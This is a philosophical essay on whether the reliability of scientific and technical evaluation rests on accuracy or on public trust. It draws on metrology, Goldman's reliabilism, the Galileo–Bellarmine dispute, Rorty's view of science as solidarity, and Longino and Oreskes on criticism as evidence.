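# Accuracy and public trust as grounds for the reliability of scientific and technical evaluation

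## What it means for an evaluation to be accurate, reliable or trusted

Scientific and technical evaluation means testing something, such as a drug, a dam, a measuring instrument or an AI model, and reporting how safe it is or how well it performs. Most people who use the results cannot repeat the tests, so they depend on the evaluator. When they call an evaluator reliable, some mean that the findings match the facts, others that qualified critics accept them, and others that the public has good reason to depend on them. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces the problem of knowing whom to depend on to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one.

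A hospital committee is deciding whether to buy a new cancer drug. A report funded by the manufacturer concludes that the drug is worth its price. The committee has to ask whether that conclusion is correct, whether other specialists who can follow the calculations accept it, and whether people who can't follow them, including patients, should depend on it. In 1999 Mark Friedberg and colleagues compared published studies of new cancer drugs by sponsor. Goldman reports that 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. That gap is a good reason for the committee to be careful, but it doesn't show that this drug is a bad buy. Companies may mostly sponsor studies of drugs they expect to do well, and the percentages don't show which of the favourable reports are wrong.

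### Accuracy, consistency and validity

Accuracy is how closely an evaluation's report matches reality. In its official vocabulary for measurement scientists, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines accuracy as the closeness of agreement between a measured value and a true value of the quantity (*2.13 measurement accuracy*). The committee adds that accuracy is not expressed as a number, but that one measurement is more accurate than another when its error is smaller.

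Consistency needs a separate word because a measurement can be consistent and still wrong. Suppose a bathroom scale always reads 2 kg too high. A man who weighs 70 kg steps on it five times and reads 72 each time. A second, jittery scale gives him 67, 73, 70, 69 and 71. Its average is exactly right, though single readings miss by as much as 3 kg. Metrologists say that the first scale has precision but lacks trueness, which JCGM's *2.14 measurement trueness* defines as the closeness of the long-run average to a reference value. Repeated weighing reveals the jitter, and averaging corrects for it, but neither reveals the constant 2 kg error. The owner can subtract that error only after learning about it from something other than the scale.

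In the statistics of testing, "reliability" often means only consistency, and in that sense the scale that reads high is fully reliable. A stronger sense matters more for evaluation, in which a reliable method or evaluator is one that tends to give accurate results across cases. The word is also used more loosely, as when JCGM, in a draft for the next edition of its vocabulary, wants measurement to remain "a reliable source of public trust", meaning roughly something that people can continue to depend on.

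A test is valid if it measures what its users say it measures. A scale that always reads 2 kg too high gives the wrong weight but still measures changes in weight correctly, so someone who goes from 72 to 69 on it has lost 3 kg. Once repaired, the scale gives the right weight too, but it would still be an invalid test of fitness if a gym used it to rank customers, because muscle adds to weight. It therefore makes little sense to call an instrument accurate or valid without saying for which question.

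### Truth, and methods that tend to reach it

Anyone who refers to a "true value" assumes that one exists. The correspondence view makes this assumption explicit by holding that a claim is true when it matches a reality independent of what anyone believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* quotes Bertrand Russell's 1912 version, in which a belief is true when there is a corresponding fact and false when there is none.

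The correspondence theory of truth has rivals. Coherence theorists hold that a true belief is one that fits with a wider system of beliefs. Their critics object that a claim may fit one person's system while its denial fits another's, which would make both true. Deflationists think that "the drug prolongs life" is true if and only if the drug prolongs life, and that talk of correspondence adds nothing to this. On their account, too, the truth of the claim depends on whether the drug prolongs life, not on what the public believes. An evaluator can therefore hold that facts are independent of opinion without first showing that the correspondence theory is correct.

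The claim that the drug is *worth its price* is harder, because it is partly about survival and partly about what an extra month of life is worth. Pluralists about truth say that correspondence makes claims about physical things true, while some other property, such as coherence, makes ethical claims true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that pluralists have trouble with claims that mix the two domains. Evaluators often make such claims.

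Correspondence concerns single claims, whereas reliability concerns how a method performs over many. Goldman (1979) connected the two in *What Is Justified Belief?*, proposing that a belief is justified when it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Philosophers call this process reliabilism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* gives the test as "mostly true beliefs or a high ratio of true to false beliefs". Goldman drew on examples. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation are often wrong, and people think little of the beliefs they produce. Perception, memory and good reasoning are mostly right. Justification also comes in degrees. Someone who had a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief than someone who glimpsed it from far away, because distant glimpses mislead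 more often. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Armstrong had already compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature in 1973.

Goldman held that a process can justify beliefs even if it sometimes errs. A reliable evaluator may therefore publish a false finding, and a careless one may reach a true one by luck. For reasoning he set a weaker standard, conditional reliability, which requires only that the conclusions be mostly true when the inputs are true. A statistician with excellent methods will still get wrong answers from falsified patient records. He also held that a person can have a justified belief without being able to show that it is justified, for instance after forgetting the evidence. This is awkward for evaluators, whose job is to convince other people, though it may be fine for private beliefs.

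Goldman also raised a difficulty that he left open, which is that the process behind any finding can be described more or less broadly. The cancer report came from an economic analysis, from a company-sponsored economic analysis, from the work of one team, and from one spreadsheet on one afternoon. A process described narrowly enough has only one instance, which makes it either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable. Goldman thought that people ordinarily describe processes broadly, but he had no exact rule for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* separates global reliability, across all or many uses of a method, from local reliability, in situations related to the one at hand. The hospital wants to know about local reliability, but a track record is mostly evidence of global reliability.

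On both views, public opinion is irrelevant to whether an evaluation is reliable, because neither definition refers to what the public believes. The scale reads 2 kg too high whether or not a whole town believes it. Opinion can still affect the results of a method. Patients who distrust researchers, for example, may drop out of a trial or give false answers. But the missing and false answers are what make the results worse, and a computer fault that corrupted the same records would do just as much damage. The American philosopher Richard Rorty rejected this account of reliability. He thought that calling inquiry objective praises unforced agreement among inquirers and adds no further relation to reality.

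### The checking problem

On the correspondence view, it is hard to tell whether a method is accurate. To show that it is, one has to compare its results with the truth, which requires some other access to the truth that may not exist. The general form of this objection is that nobody can step outside their own mind and compare their thoughts with reality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on correspondence describes this as perhaps the most effective objection in turning people against the theory.

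*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a paper on the use of AI against misinformation, contains a more practical version of this problem. Computer scientists need to know that a process is reliable to know that the items it picks out are truly misinformation, but they need to know that those items are truly misinformation to know that the process is reliable. Unless they can establish one of these independently, their reasoning is circular.

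Defenders of correspondence reply that the general objection rests on two mistaken assumptions. The first is that nobody can know something without also knowing that their belief is true, which standard definitions of knowledge do not require. The second is that, if truth is correspondence, people must recognise it *as* correspondence. By that standard, nobody ignorant of the formula H₂O could have known that the Nile contains water. These replies seem good enough to save knowledge from the sceptic, but they help an evaluator less. A person can know something without being able to show it, but an evaluator asks strangers to act on a finding, and saying "our method is in fact reliable" gives them no grounds for doing so.

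A reference standard can sometimes break the circle. If the owner of a scale borrows a 10 kg reference weight and the scale reads 12, the owner knows the scale is wrong. The accuracy of the reference weight depends in turn on the standard used to calibrate it, and so on until the chain ends in an agreed definition of the kilogram. Economic analyses of drugs cannot be calibrated this way, because there is no drug of known worth to test them on.

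When an evaluation can't be checked against a known standard, people tend to ask whether other experts agree. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues that this is a weaker check than it looks. Experts may agree because each sought the truth, or some may keep their objections but go along for practical reasons once they feel they have had a fair hearing. The second kind of consensus can be sensible, but it is a sign of justified agreement rather than of truth. An outsider will have a hard time telling which kind it is.

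### How a layperson can choose between experts

Laypeople are in a worse position than experts, because a scientist who doubts a colleague can at least start from her own opinions about the subject. Goldman's novice, faced with two experts who contradict each other, has no such opinions, or none that he is ready to use. He could try to settle the issue himself or judge the two experts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls the first option extremely unpromising, since the experts' training gives them a large advantage. Goldman also looks for ways to judge the experts. He defines an expert as someone with a substantial stock of true beliefs in a field and the skill to use them to answer new questions. A "reputational" expert is someone widely believed to be an expert, rightly or wrongly.

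He lists five kinds of evidence that could help a novice tell the experts apart: the arguments the experts present, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the experts' competence (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

A novice cannot check most of the premises in experts' arguments, so the arguments are of limited help to him. He can still watch how the experts respond to each other. If one expert answers every point her rival raises, while the rival leaves her points unanswered, she probably knows more, though this does not prove it. Quick, polished replies are weak evidence of expertise, because a coached witness can give them too.

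Counting heads seems more promising, and here Goldman works through the probabilities. Let H be the disputed claim, and let X and Y be two experts who both believe it. How far their shared belief should move the novice depends on this product:

[P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)]

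The left-hand bracket measures how strongly X's belief supports H, and the right-hand bracket measures how much support Y's belief adds. Suppose that X believes claims like H 80% of the time when they are true and 20% of the time when they are false. The left-hand bracket is then 4, and a novice who started at even odds should be 80% confident in H. If Y is equally good and fully independent of X, the right-hand bracket is also 4, the odds rise to 16 to 1, and the novice's confidence should rise to about 94%. Now suppose instead that Y blindly follows X, believing H whenever X does, whether or not it is true. The right-hand bracket is then 1, and the novice should stay at 80%, even if ten thousand more such followers agree. The bracket is also 1 if Y follows X only 40% of the time, but equally often whether H is true or false. Y's belief adds support only if he might have caught X's mistake,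 for example by running his own experiment or checking X's reasoning for errors.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, a novice may treat experts' opinions as independent and add them up. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field very commonly take some of their views from the same third party, and novices have reason to know it. Goldman's view seems safer, at least where a few laboratories or textbooks dominate a field. Credentials have the same problem, since they record that other experts found someone's methods and beliefs acceptable.

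A novice can find out about experts' interests more easily, and the difference between 5% and 38% suggests that those interests are worth checking. Knowing about them helps most when only one of the two experts has something to gain. A bias that a whole discipline shares, such as a habit of overstating its evidence to win funding, is much harder to see from outside, and it also makes the number of experts on each side an unreliable guide.

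Goldman has the highest hopes for track records. A novice who can't judge an expert's answer when it is given can sometimes check it later, once something happens that untrained people can see for themselves. When Goldman was writing, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. Anyone can also tell whether a car runs after the mechanic's repair. Experts who have passed such tests can then train others and vouch for them. Still, a juror has no chance to research an expert witness's record, and a hospital that buys the cancer drug may never find out how the same patients would have done without it. Goldman called his conclusion "decidedly mixed".

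### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust, in the broad sense, is the attitude of depending on someone's word or work without checking it oneself. Many philosophers use the word more narrowly, to mean something beyond mere reliance. In *Objectivity, shared values, and trust*, Metzen (2024) discusses an example from Annette Baier (1986). Immanuel Kant's neighbours may have set their clocks by his regular walk, but they merely relied on him. If he had slept in, they could have felt disappointed, but hardly betrayed. Drivers rely on their cars in the same way. Some philosophers of science infer that people can only rely on scientific procedures, since a procedure cannot betray anyone. Metzen disagrees, arguing that people can reasonably feel betrayed when they learn that something was wrong with the process behind a scientific claim, which means that their earlier attitude was trust.

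Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, distinguishes trust from reliance by how much people assume beforehand, whereas Baier distinguishes them by what people may feel when things go wrong. To trust a scientist's report, according to Machery, is to think and act on the assumption that the scientist has good reasons for it. To rely on the report is to assume only that the scientist is able to have good reasons and is trying to. Baseball managers rely on hitters whom they do not trust to hit. Ty Cobb, with a career average of .366, failed far more often than he succeeded. Similarly, a lost hiker can rely on directions from a stranger who isn't sure, following them but asking again when somebody else comes along. The hospital committee could rely on the sponsored report in this sense by using it while continuing to look for other evidence.

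Trustworthiness is a property of the source, not the audience, and requires competence, honesty and the freedom to report. Machery's test for justified reliance, which requires genuine signs of competence and of the right intention, covers the first two. Freedom needs separate attention because, if a sponsor can withhold unfavourable findings, even a competent and honest analyst will build up a published record that is too favourable. Trust is warranted when people have good reasons for it and the source is in fact trustworthy.

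Accuracy and trust can therefore occur together or apart. The lower row of the table adapts an example of Goldman's.

| | Trusted | Not trusted |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | Astronomers predict an eclipse correctly, and travellers book rooms along its path. | A hospital ignores a sound report on a cancer drug because the manufacturer paid for it. |
| **Inaccurate** | A driver resting with her eyes closed believes a man who calls out the colours of passing cars. He is guessing. | She opens her eyes, sees that he is wearing a blindfold, and stops believing him. |

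The driver did nothing wrong by believing him at first. The hospital's suspicion may be just as reasonable, and it may still deprive patients of a good drug.

### Three meanings of "rests on"

People who disagree about whether reliability rests on accuracy or on trust may be asking different questions. One may be asking what reliability is. Goldman (1979) defines it as a tendency to produce true beliefs, which does not depend on the public. Another may be asking how to recognise reliability, in which case track records, interests and agreement among independent critics all count as evidence. Someone in government may care mainly about what makes reliable work effective in public life. That takes trust as well as accuracy, because a sound report cannot help patients if no hospital believes it.

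These are easy to confuse. Someone can treat expert agreement as the best sign of reliability without thinking that reliability is agreement, just as a doctor can treat fever as a sign of infection without thinking that infection is fever. Goldman also argues that agreement is a sign of reliability only if facts have some influence on what experts believe. On one reading of the sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar, scientists' beliefs come entirely from negotiation with other scientists. If that were so, Y would be as likely to agree with X when H is false as when it is true, the right-hand bracket would always be 1, and no amount of agreement would be evidence for anything. One reply, from the checking problem, is that if people can check the match with reality only by collecting more agreement, it is not obvious what the match adds, or that what reliability consists in and how people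 recognise it are separate questions.

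## Galileo, Bellarmine and Rorty's view of science as solidarity

Rorty built a view of science on that reply. In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), he argued that if people can check a belief only against other beliefs, philosophers should stop explaining knowledge as a match with reality and look at how people justify beliefs to one another. The mirror in the title stands for the view he attacked, that the mind reflects the world and knowledge is an accurate reflection. Late in the book he turned to the quarrel between Galileo and Cardinal Robert Bellarmine over whether the Earth moves. This looks like a very hard case for his view, because Galileo seems to have had the facts on his side and Bellarmine only scripture.

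### What Galileo and Bellarmine disagreed about

Vanrie and Van Dyck (2021) point out that Bellarmine looked through Galileo's telescope and also asked the Jesuit astronomers of the Collegio Romano for their opinion. This contradicts a popular version of the story, which the philosopher Paul Boghossian repeats in *Fear of Knowledge* (2006), in which Bellarmine refused to look because scripture was a better source. Bellarmine did not dispute what Galileo had seen, but disagreed with him about what followed from it.

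Astronomers had known since antiquity that incompatible models of the heavens could fit the same observations. Most sixteenth-century astronomers wanted to know the true arrangement but doubted that anyone could find it from the Earth. Copernicus's book, which placed the Sun at the centre, appeared in 1543. An unsigned preface, added without his knowledge, presented the model only as a method of calculation.

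In 1610 Galileo observed with his telescope that Venus has a full cycle of phases, like the Moon, so Venus must circle the Sun. This ruled out Ptolemy's system, in which Venus circles the Earth, but not that of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a stationary Earth. Tycho's model predicted the same phases as Copernicus's, and it was gaining followers.

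Galileo and Bellarmine both believed that the Bible was the word of God, contained no falsehoods, and could not conflict with what people learn by observation and reasoning. If the Bible and astronomy seemed to conflict, they thought, either someone had misread the Bible or someone had not really proved the astronomy. In his letter to the Grand Duchess Christina (1615), Galileo argued that the church should not commit itself to a reading of scripture that observation and reason might one day overturn. He didn't claim to have proved his astronomy yet, but he was confident that a proof would come. On questions that no observation could settle, such as whether the stars are alive, he was content to follow the church's traditional reading.

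Bellarmine answered in a letter of the same year. The Council of Trent had told Catholics to follow the Church Fathers wherever they agreed on matters of faith, and Galileo took this to leave astronomy out. Bellarmine held that everything in the Bible is a matter of faith because of who said it. But in a passage that the historian of astronomy Owen Gingerich quotes, he granted that a "true demonstration" of the Earth's motion would oblige theologians to take great care in explaining the verses that seemed to contradict it, though nobody had shown him one. He added that a model can "save the appearances", meaning predict what astronomers see, without being true. He was right, since in 1615 Tycho's model saved the same appearances.

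The Roman Inquisition ended the discussion in February 1616 by declaring the idea of a motionless Sun at the centre of the world "foolish and absurd in philosophy, and formally heretical". According to Church Life Journal's *Even Doctors of the Church Make Theological Mistakes Now and Again*, Galileo met Bellarmine, then 73, on the evening of 26 February. The Inquisition ordered Galileo not to hold, teach or defend the Copernican theory, and in March the Congregation of the Index suspended Copernicus's book "until corrected". Galileo was not tried until 1633, twelve years after Bellarmine died.

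### Was Bellarmine being unscientific?

Rorty accepted that the Earth moves, but he asked whether any standard available in Galileo's time made scripture the wrong kind of evidence on the question.

Rorty began with the values that the historian of science Thomas Kuhn said scientists use to choose between theories: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. In the part of the passage that First Things' *Inventing science* quotes, Rorty argues that Bellarmine could have accepted the whole list, even though it does not include saving the church from embarrassment and so seems to count against him. Bellarmine could grant that Copernicus's theory was accurate, consistent, simple and perhaps even fruitful for navigation and calculating planetary positions. On Rorty's account, he disagreed only about its scope. He thought the theory did not extend to the real structure of the heavens,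 because he took scripture to be excellent independent evidence that this structure was roughly Ptolemy's.

Rorty argues that a modern critic who objects that scripture isn't evidence about planets needs some prior way of telling which statements bear on which others. He calls this a "grid", a word he borrows from Michel Foucault. He thinks Europeans worked out the modern grid, which separates science from theology, during the later seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, partly through quarrels like this one. If so, Galileo could not have appealed to it in 1615, and no theory of knowledge could have discovered it before people made it.

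The extracts in *Rorty and Boghossian on Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine* (2011) show that Rorty allowed people who share Galileo's values to call Bellarmine unscientific, and he counted nearly everyone, himself included, among them. He denied only that some neutral standard of rationality had obliged them to adopt those values. In his view, Galileo "won the argument", and his heirs judge by the values that prevailed. Rorty then asked what could show that this dispute differs in kind from the one between Kerensky and Lenin, the rival leaders of revolutionary Russia in 1917.

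Boghossian takes this to be relativism about evidence. He argues that since Bellarmine trusted his eyes when he saw that the Moon was half full, he had no principled reason to overrule them about the layout of the sky, and that a rule that says otherwise is ad hoc. Vanrie and Van Dyck reply that Bellarmine did have a reason, because anyone can see the Moon, but nobody in 1615 could see how the whole system was arranged, and more than one arrangement fitted what they saw. Galileo was also extrapolating when he treated the steady progress of his observations as a sign that a proof was coming, which went well beyond what his contemporaries understood by a demonstration. Both men accepted, in the abstract, Galileo's rule of caution and Bellarmine's rule of following the Church Fathers. They disagreed about which rule covered the motion of the Earth, and neither could settle that without assuming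 his own answer. Vanrie and Van Dyck conclude that there was no fact of the matter about whose procedure was more rational.

This supports Rorty but also narrows his claim. He writes as if Galileo and Bellarmine had entirely different grids of relevance, but they shared most of one and disagreed about a boundary. New evidence can sometimes settle a dispute of that kind. In 1728 James Bradley explained a small yearly shift in the apparent positions of stars by the Earth's motion, and in 1838 Friedrich Bessel measured how the apparent position of a nearby star changes as the Earth moves from one side of the Sun to the other. Astronomers were by then already working inside the modern grid, as Rorty could say, but the observations also bear on the exception that Bellarmine had allowed in 1615. He required such strong proof that they might not have persuaded him. Even so, a change in European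 values only partly explains why Galileo's side won.

### From objectivity to solidarity

*Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* was mostly an attack on other people's theories. Rorty set out his alternative in two later essays, *Solidarity or Objectivity?* (1985) and *Science as Solidarity* (1987).

Rorty's argument supports the old objection that nobody can compare a belief directly with reality. Suppose an astronomer wants to check the belief that Venus is now a crescent. When he looks through a telescope, light falls on his eye. The light involves no concepts, but it doesn't yet give him a reason to believe anything. He has a reason once he judges that the bright shape is a crescent, and that judgement depends on other beliefs, such as that the lenses don't distort. So he has compared one belief with others. Rorty took this point from Wilfrid Sellars, who had argued that raw experience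 cannot justify a belief by itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Rorty* (2001), Rorty combined it with an argument from Willard Van Orman Quine and concluded that people understand knowledge once they understand how a society justifies beliefs.

A defender of correspondence may accept all this and still use the idea to explain why science succeeds, saying that Newton's theory predicts eclipses because it corresponds to the way things are. In *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989), Rorty compared this with saying that opium makes people sleepy because it has a "dormitive power". Masses and gravity explain eclipses, and adding that the theory corresponds to reality provides no further mechanism or prediction.

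The comparison is persuasive for a single theory, but less so for a method. "Opium has a dormitive power" is a poor explanation of how opium works, but a patient who took opium and brandy together can learn from it which to blame for the drowsiness. Similarly, if we learn that one laboratory's methods tend to give accurate results and another's don't, we know whose next result to use. Rorty could redescribe this as knowing which laboratory's findings will survive later criticism. He would then have to explain why the same laboratory's findings keep surviving, and the obvious explanation is that its methods tend to get things right.

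Rorty distinguished two meanings of "rational". The first is methodical, with criteria of success fixed in advance. Science is a disappointing example of this, because scientists often revise their criteria as they go, as Galileo did with the notion of a demonstration. The second is something like "reasonable", which covers tolerance, curiosity, respect for colleagues' opinions, willingness to listen, and reliance on persuasion instead of force. Rorty thought that scientists have these virtues to an unusual degree and that they have no additional virtue called rationality. He saw good science as a model for the rest of culture because its institutions let people argue freely until they agree. He understood objectivity as unforced agreement, and the desire for objectivity as a desire to extend that agreement to as many people as possible, which is what he meant by solidarity.

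The agreement Rorty admired was unforced. After 1616 a Catholic astronomer could not openly defend the motion of the Earth as fact, so the agreement of Catholic astronomers that it stood still was not of this kind. One can therefore accept Rorty's claim that Bellarmine argued reasonably and still condemn, by Rorty's own standard, how Bellarmine's side ended the argument.

### What Rorty did not say about truth

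The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states explicitly that truth does not reduce to justification in Rorty's mature work. Readers often take him to hold that truth is whatever the public trusts, or whatever one's colleagues accept, partly because of his own earlier statements. In 1979 he suggested that truth might be no more than what our peers let us get away with saying, and as late as 1982 he was still drawing on William James's account of truth as what is good in the way of belief. Soon afterwards he gave up defining truth at all.

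Rorty's *Pragmatism, Davidson and Truth* (1986) describes three uses of the word "true". People use it to endorse a claim. They use it to talk about sentences, since calling the sentence "the Earth moves" true amounts to claiming that the Earth moves. They also use it for caution, when they say that a belief is fully justified but perhaps not true. For example, a European astronomer in 1600 was justified in believing that Venus circles the Earth, but the belief was false. If "true" meant "trusted by the public" or "accepted by experts", the cautious remark would contradict itself, because an accepted belief would already be true.

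For Rorty, the caution is that a future audience may have better evidence or a better idea, and people who now accept the belief may have to give it up. He did not think that inquirers could aim at truth separately from justification. Suppose the head of a laboratory tells her staff to make sure that their findings are well supported, and also to make sure that they are true. The second instruction gives them nothing more to do.

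Rorty also accepted that the world causes people's beliefs. The Earth was moving before anyone thought so, and agreement in Rome that it stood still could not change that. If Venus had shown no phases, Galileo would have seen something else through his telescope and formed different beliefs. In Rorty's view, the world exists independently of us, but descriptions of it do not, because people have to make the sentences. He went further in a 2000 reply to the philosopher Bjørn Ramberg, where he admitted that he had been wrong to move from attacking the idea that true statements represent reality's intrinsic nature to denying that true statements get things right.

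The concession considerably narrows the gap between Rorty and the correspondence view, since both now allow that an evaluator may have everyone's agreement and still be wrong about the drug. They still disagree about whether "getting things right" can explain or justify a community's way of working or is merely a compliment to the results.

### McDowell on answering to the world

John McDowell shared much of Rorty's suspicion of traditional theories of knowledge but thought Rorty had rejected too much. In *Mind and World* (1994), he argued that a cause can excuse a belief without justifying it. If a blow to the head makes a man believe that Venus is a crescent, he isn't to blame for the belief, but he has no reason for it. McDowell worried that, if the world only causes beliefs, the light from Venus gives us no more reason for the belief than the blow does. Thought would then be "frictionless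 spinning in a void", with each belief constrained only by other beliefs.

McDowell proposed that concepts are already at work in seeing. An astronomer who sees *that Venus is a crescent* takes in a fact, rather than a raw sensation that she then interprets, and that fact is the reason for her belief. This respects Sellars's point that nothing unconceptualised can justify a belief, but it makes her answerable to how Venus is as well as to her colleagues. McDowell later illustrated the difference with cold fusion. Whether anyone has achieved it in a laboratory is a different question from whether other scientists will let a person claim it. To answer the first, a chemist has to investigate the apparatus rather than survey her colleagues.

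Rorty replied in an essay on what he called "the very idea of human answerability to the world". He could find no useful meaning in the notion that the world itself supplies reasons. A community trains its members to say "crescent" when a certain pattern of light reaches their eyes. It accepts their reports because people with this training are usually right about crescents, and because anyone who doubts a report can challenge it. The belief that came from a blow to the head has no such training behind it. On this account, the chemist looks at the apparatus because her colleagues will ask what it showed, and once she can answer all their objections, she has no further duty to the world. Rorty also suspected that answerability to the world was a leftover from religion, with reality replacing God as the authority before whom people must justify themselves.

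This explains the blow to the head well enough. It is less convincing about the chemist, because it assumes that her colleagues will ask about the apparatus. A community might ask only whether a result pleased its patrons, and its members could then satisfy one another completely. Rorty would say that his own community does better because it wants predictions that come true. McDowell can say more directly that the members of the other community have stopped asking about cold fusion. Rorty's reply also relies on observers being "usually right" about crescents. His concession to Ramberg entitles him to the phrase, but being usually right is very close to what Goldman called reliability.

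### Whether usefulness needs facts

Rorty described natural science as predicting and controlling things, and he thought of scientific vocabularies as tools for doing so. Critics answer that a tool either works or it doesn't. If astronomical tables put Mars in the wrong part of the sky, they have failed, no matter how many astronomers admire them. Bertrand Russell had made much the same complaint about William James, arguing that to find out whether a belief works, one has to find out whether it is *true* that it works.

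For Rorty, "the tables work" is one more belief that may turn out to be false. Astronomers justify it in the ordinary way, by looking at the sky and comparing notes, without having to establish a relation called correspondence. He also insisted that usefulness depends on a purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point by noting that nobody can say whether a hammer, a saw or a pair of scissors is better in general. Bellarmine was willing to grant that Copernicus's model worked for calculating where the planets would be, but it worked badly for someone who wanted to protect the authority of the Church Fathers. Successful prediction could not settle the dispute until people agreed on how much it should count.

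This seems right as a reply to Russell, since people can judge whether a tool works without a theory of truth. But anyone who gives it concedes an important point, that once people have chosen a purpose, they have no say in whether the tool achieves it. Most evaluators work for clients who have already chosen. A hospital that buys a cancer drug wants its patients to live longer, and negotiation can't change whether they do. In such a case, a follower of Rorty and a believer in the correspondence theory of truth would recommend the same trials and read the results the same way.

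Bernard Williams, who reviewed Rorty's *Consequences of Pragmatism* for The New York Review of Books, raised a different objection. Scientists work hard partly because they think they are finding out how things are. If Rorty convinced them that they were only producing convenient descriptions, they might stop, and science would lose the usefulness he valued. Rorty had answered a similar worry about politics by pointing out that liberal societies survived the decline of religious belief, although many people had expected them to fall apart. By the same reasoning, scientists could stop believing that true statements correspond to reality and still keep their habits. Both men were predicting how people would behave, without much evidence. Rorty's prediction is at least plausible for working scientists, few of whom rely on a theory of truth in their daily work.

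### The charge of relativism

*Solidarity or Objectivity?* separates three claims that people call relativism, and Rorty accepted only the third. The first is that every belief is as good as every other, which he agreed refutes itself. The second is that "true" means something different in each society, which he rejected because people everywhere use the word to commend what they believe. The third is that nothing useful can be said about truth or rationality apart from describing the procedures of justification that a given society, namely our own, uses. Holding that all justification happens inside a community therefore does not seem to commit him to treating Galileo's community and Bellarmine's as equally good.

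Rorty held that everyone must judge by their own standards, a view he called ethnocentrism. He denied that this makes all societies equal, since people using their own standards will find some societies' beliefs better than others'. He could therefore say that Bellarmine was wrong about the Earth and that it was good that Galileo won. But he could not produce an argument that Bellarmine would have been irrational to reject, and he thought nobody else could either. People who disagree this deeply persuade each other, if at all, by describing and comparing concrete alternatives and the kinds of life that go with them.

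Tartaglia's essay *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature*, named after Rorty's book, makes the familiar objection that Rorty's conclusion undermines his own strategy. If people can redescribe the world endlessly and there is no objective truth, Rorty's description of knowledge has no better claim to acceptance than the one it was supposed to replace. Rorty usually answered that he was proposing a way to talk, to be judged by its results, and had not discovered anything about the nature of knowledge. This answer is consistent, but it means he cannot say that his opponents are mistaken, only that people would do better to stop talking as they do.

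Ethnocentrism also has a more practical problem. The advice to begin from the standards of one's own community is clear when the disagreement is with strangers, but Galileo and Bellarmine were both learned Italian Catholics who quoted the same authorities. "Our standards" did not favour either of them, because they were arguing about what those standards required. In modern disputes over expert findings, both parties often claim to stand for good science, and an appeal to "our" standards only raises the question of who belongs to the community.

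### Criticism as evidence of truth

The philosopher Helen Longino and the historian of science Naomi Oreskes agree with Rorty that science is a social achievement. But they treat agreement reached through open criticism as evidence that a claim is true, not as a substitute for truth.

Longino starts from the gap between data and hypotheses. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) she discusses chipped stones from the time of early humans. Researchers who assumed that male hunting drove human evolution took the stones for hunting tools. Others, who assumed that female gathering had been at least as important, took the same stones for tools used to dig up and prepare plants. Each group needed background assumptions to turn the stones into evidence, and someone who shares an assumption with all her colleagues will rarely notice it. Outsiders are more likely to, so Longino thinks that objectivity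 belongs to communities, and that a community is more objective the better it meets four conditions. It needs recognised places for criticism, such as journals and conferences. Its members must respond to criticism and sometimes change their minds. They need public standards that critics can appeal to. They must also treat one another as intellectual equals, with differences in authority that reflect competence and not wealth or power.

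Rorty could agree with all of this so far. Longino departs from him in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), where she sets two requirements for a claim to count as a community's knowledge. The claim must have survived criticism from as many points of view as are available, in a community that meets the four conditions. It must also conform to the thing it is about well enough for the community's members to carry out their projects with that thing. "Conformation" is her general term for the ways in which a representation can succeed, including literal truth and the looser fit of a map or a model. The reference to projects brings her closer to Rorty than her critics sometimes notice. But on her definition, a community that meets all four conditions still lacks knowledge if its map is useless, and further discussion will not give it any unless the map improves.

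In *Why Trust Science?* (2019), Oreskes draws on history to reject the idea of a single scientific method that guarantees results, and bases trust on the way scientific communities vet claims. Several of her cases are failures. In 1873 Edward Clarke, a Boston physician who had taught at Harvard, argued that higher education would damage women's reproductive health by using up the body's limited supply of energy. He relied on seven patients. Mary Putnam Jacobi, one of the few female doctors of the time, criticised the theory and collected evidence against it, but many educated men continued to take it seriously. Oreskes concludes that people should look at who took part in a consensus as well as how many agreed. Clarke's supporters had much in common with one another, and the people best placed to see the theory's flaws had little standing in the profession.

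A calculation in the style of Goldman's shows why agreement is stronger evidence when critics are free to object. Suppose that a competent critic who reads a report will object 70% of the time if its conclusion is false and 10% of the time if it is true. Her silence is then 30% likely if the conclusion is false and 90% likely if it is true, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the conclusion by three. A reader who began at even odds should now be 75% confident, and the silence of a second, independent critic would raise this to 90%. But if both critics had signed contracts that forbade them to comment, they would be silent whether the report was right or wrong, and the reader should stay at 50%.

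Rorty can accept the arithmetic, since he can give "true" its ordinary use, but he wants critics for different reasons. Longino and Oreskes value criticism because it catches errors, so they can ask whether a given form of it catches many. Rorty valued free discussion for its own sake, as part of a decent society, and believed that truth would take care of itself if people looked after freedom. But people without a telescope cannot find out whether Venus has phases, however free and friendly their discussion is. Longino and Oreskes seem to have the better account for evaluation, because it requires critics who are in a position to find something out.

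### Who was free to object, and who was persuaded?

A follower of Rorty would still ask any evaluator whether critics were free to object and whether anyone had persuaded them. These are good questions, and neither requires a theory of truth. After February 1616, Galileo was not free to object, and there is no sign that anyone had persuaded him.

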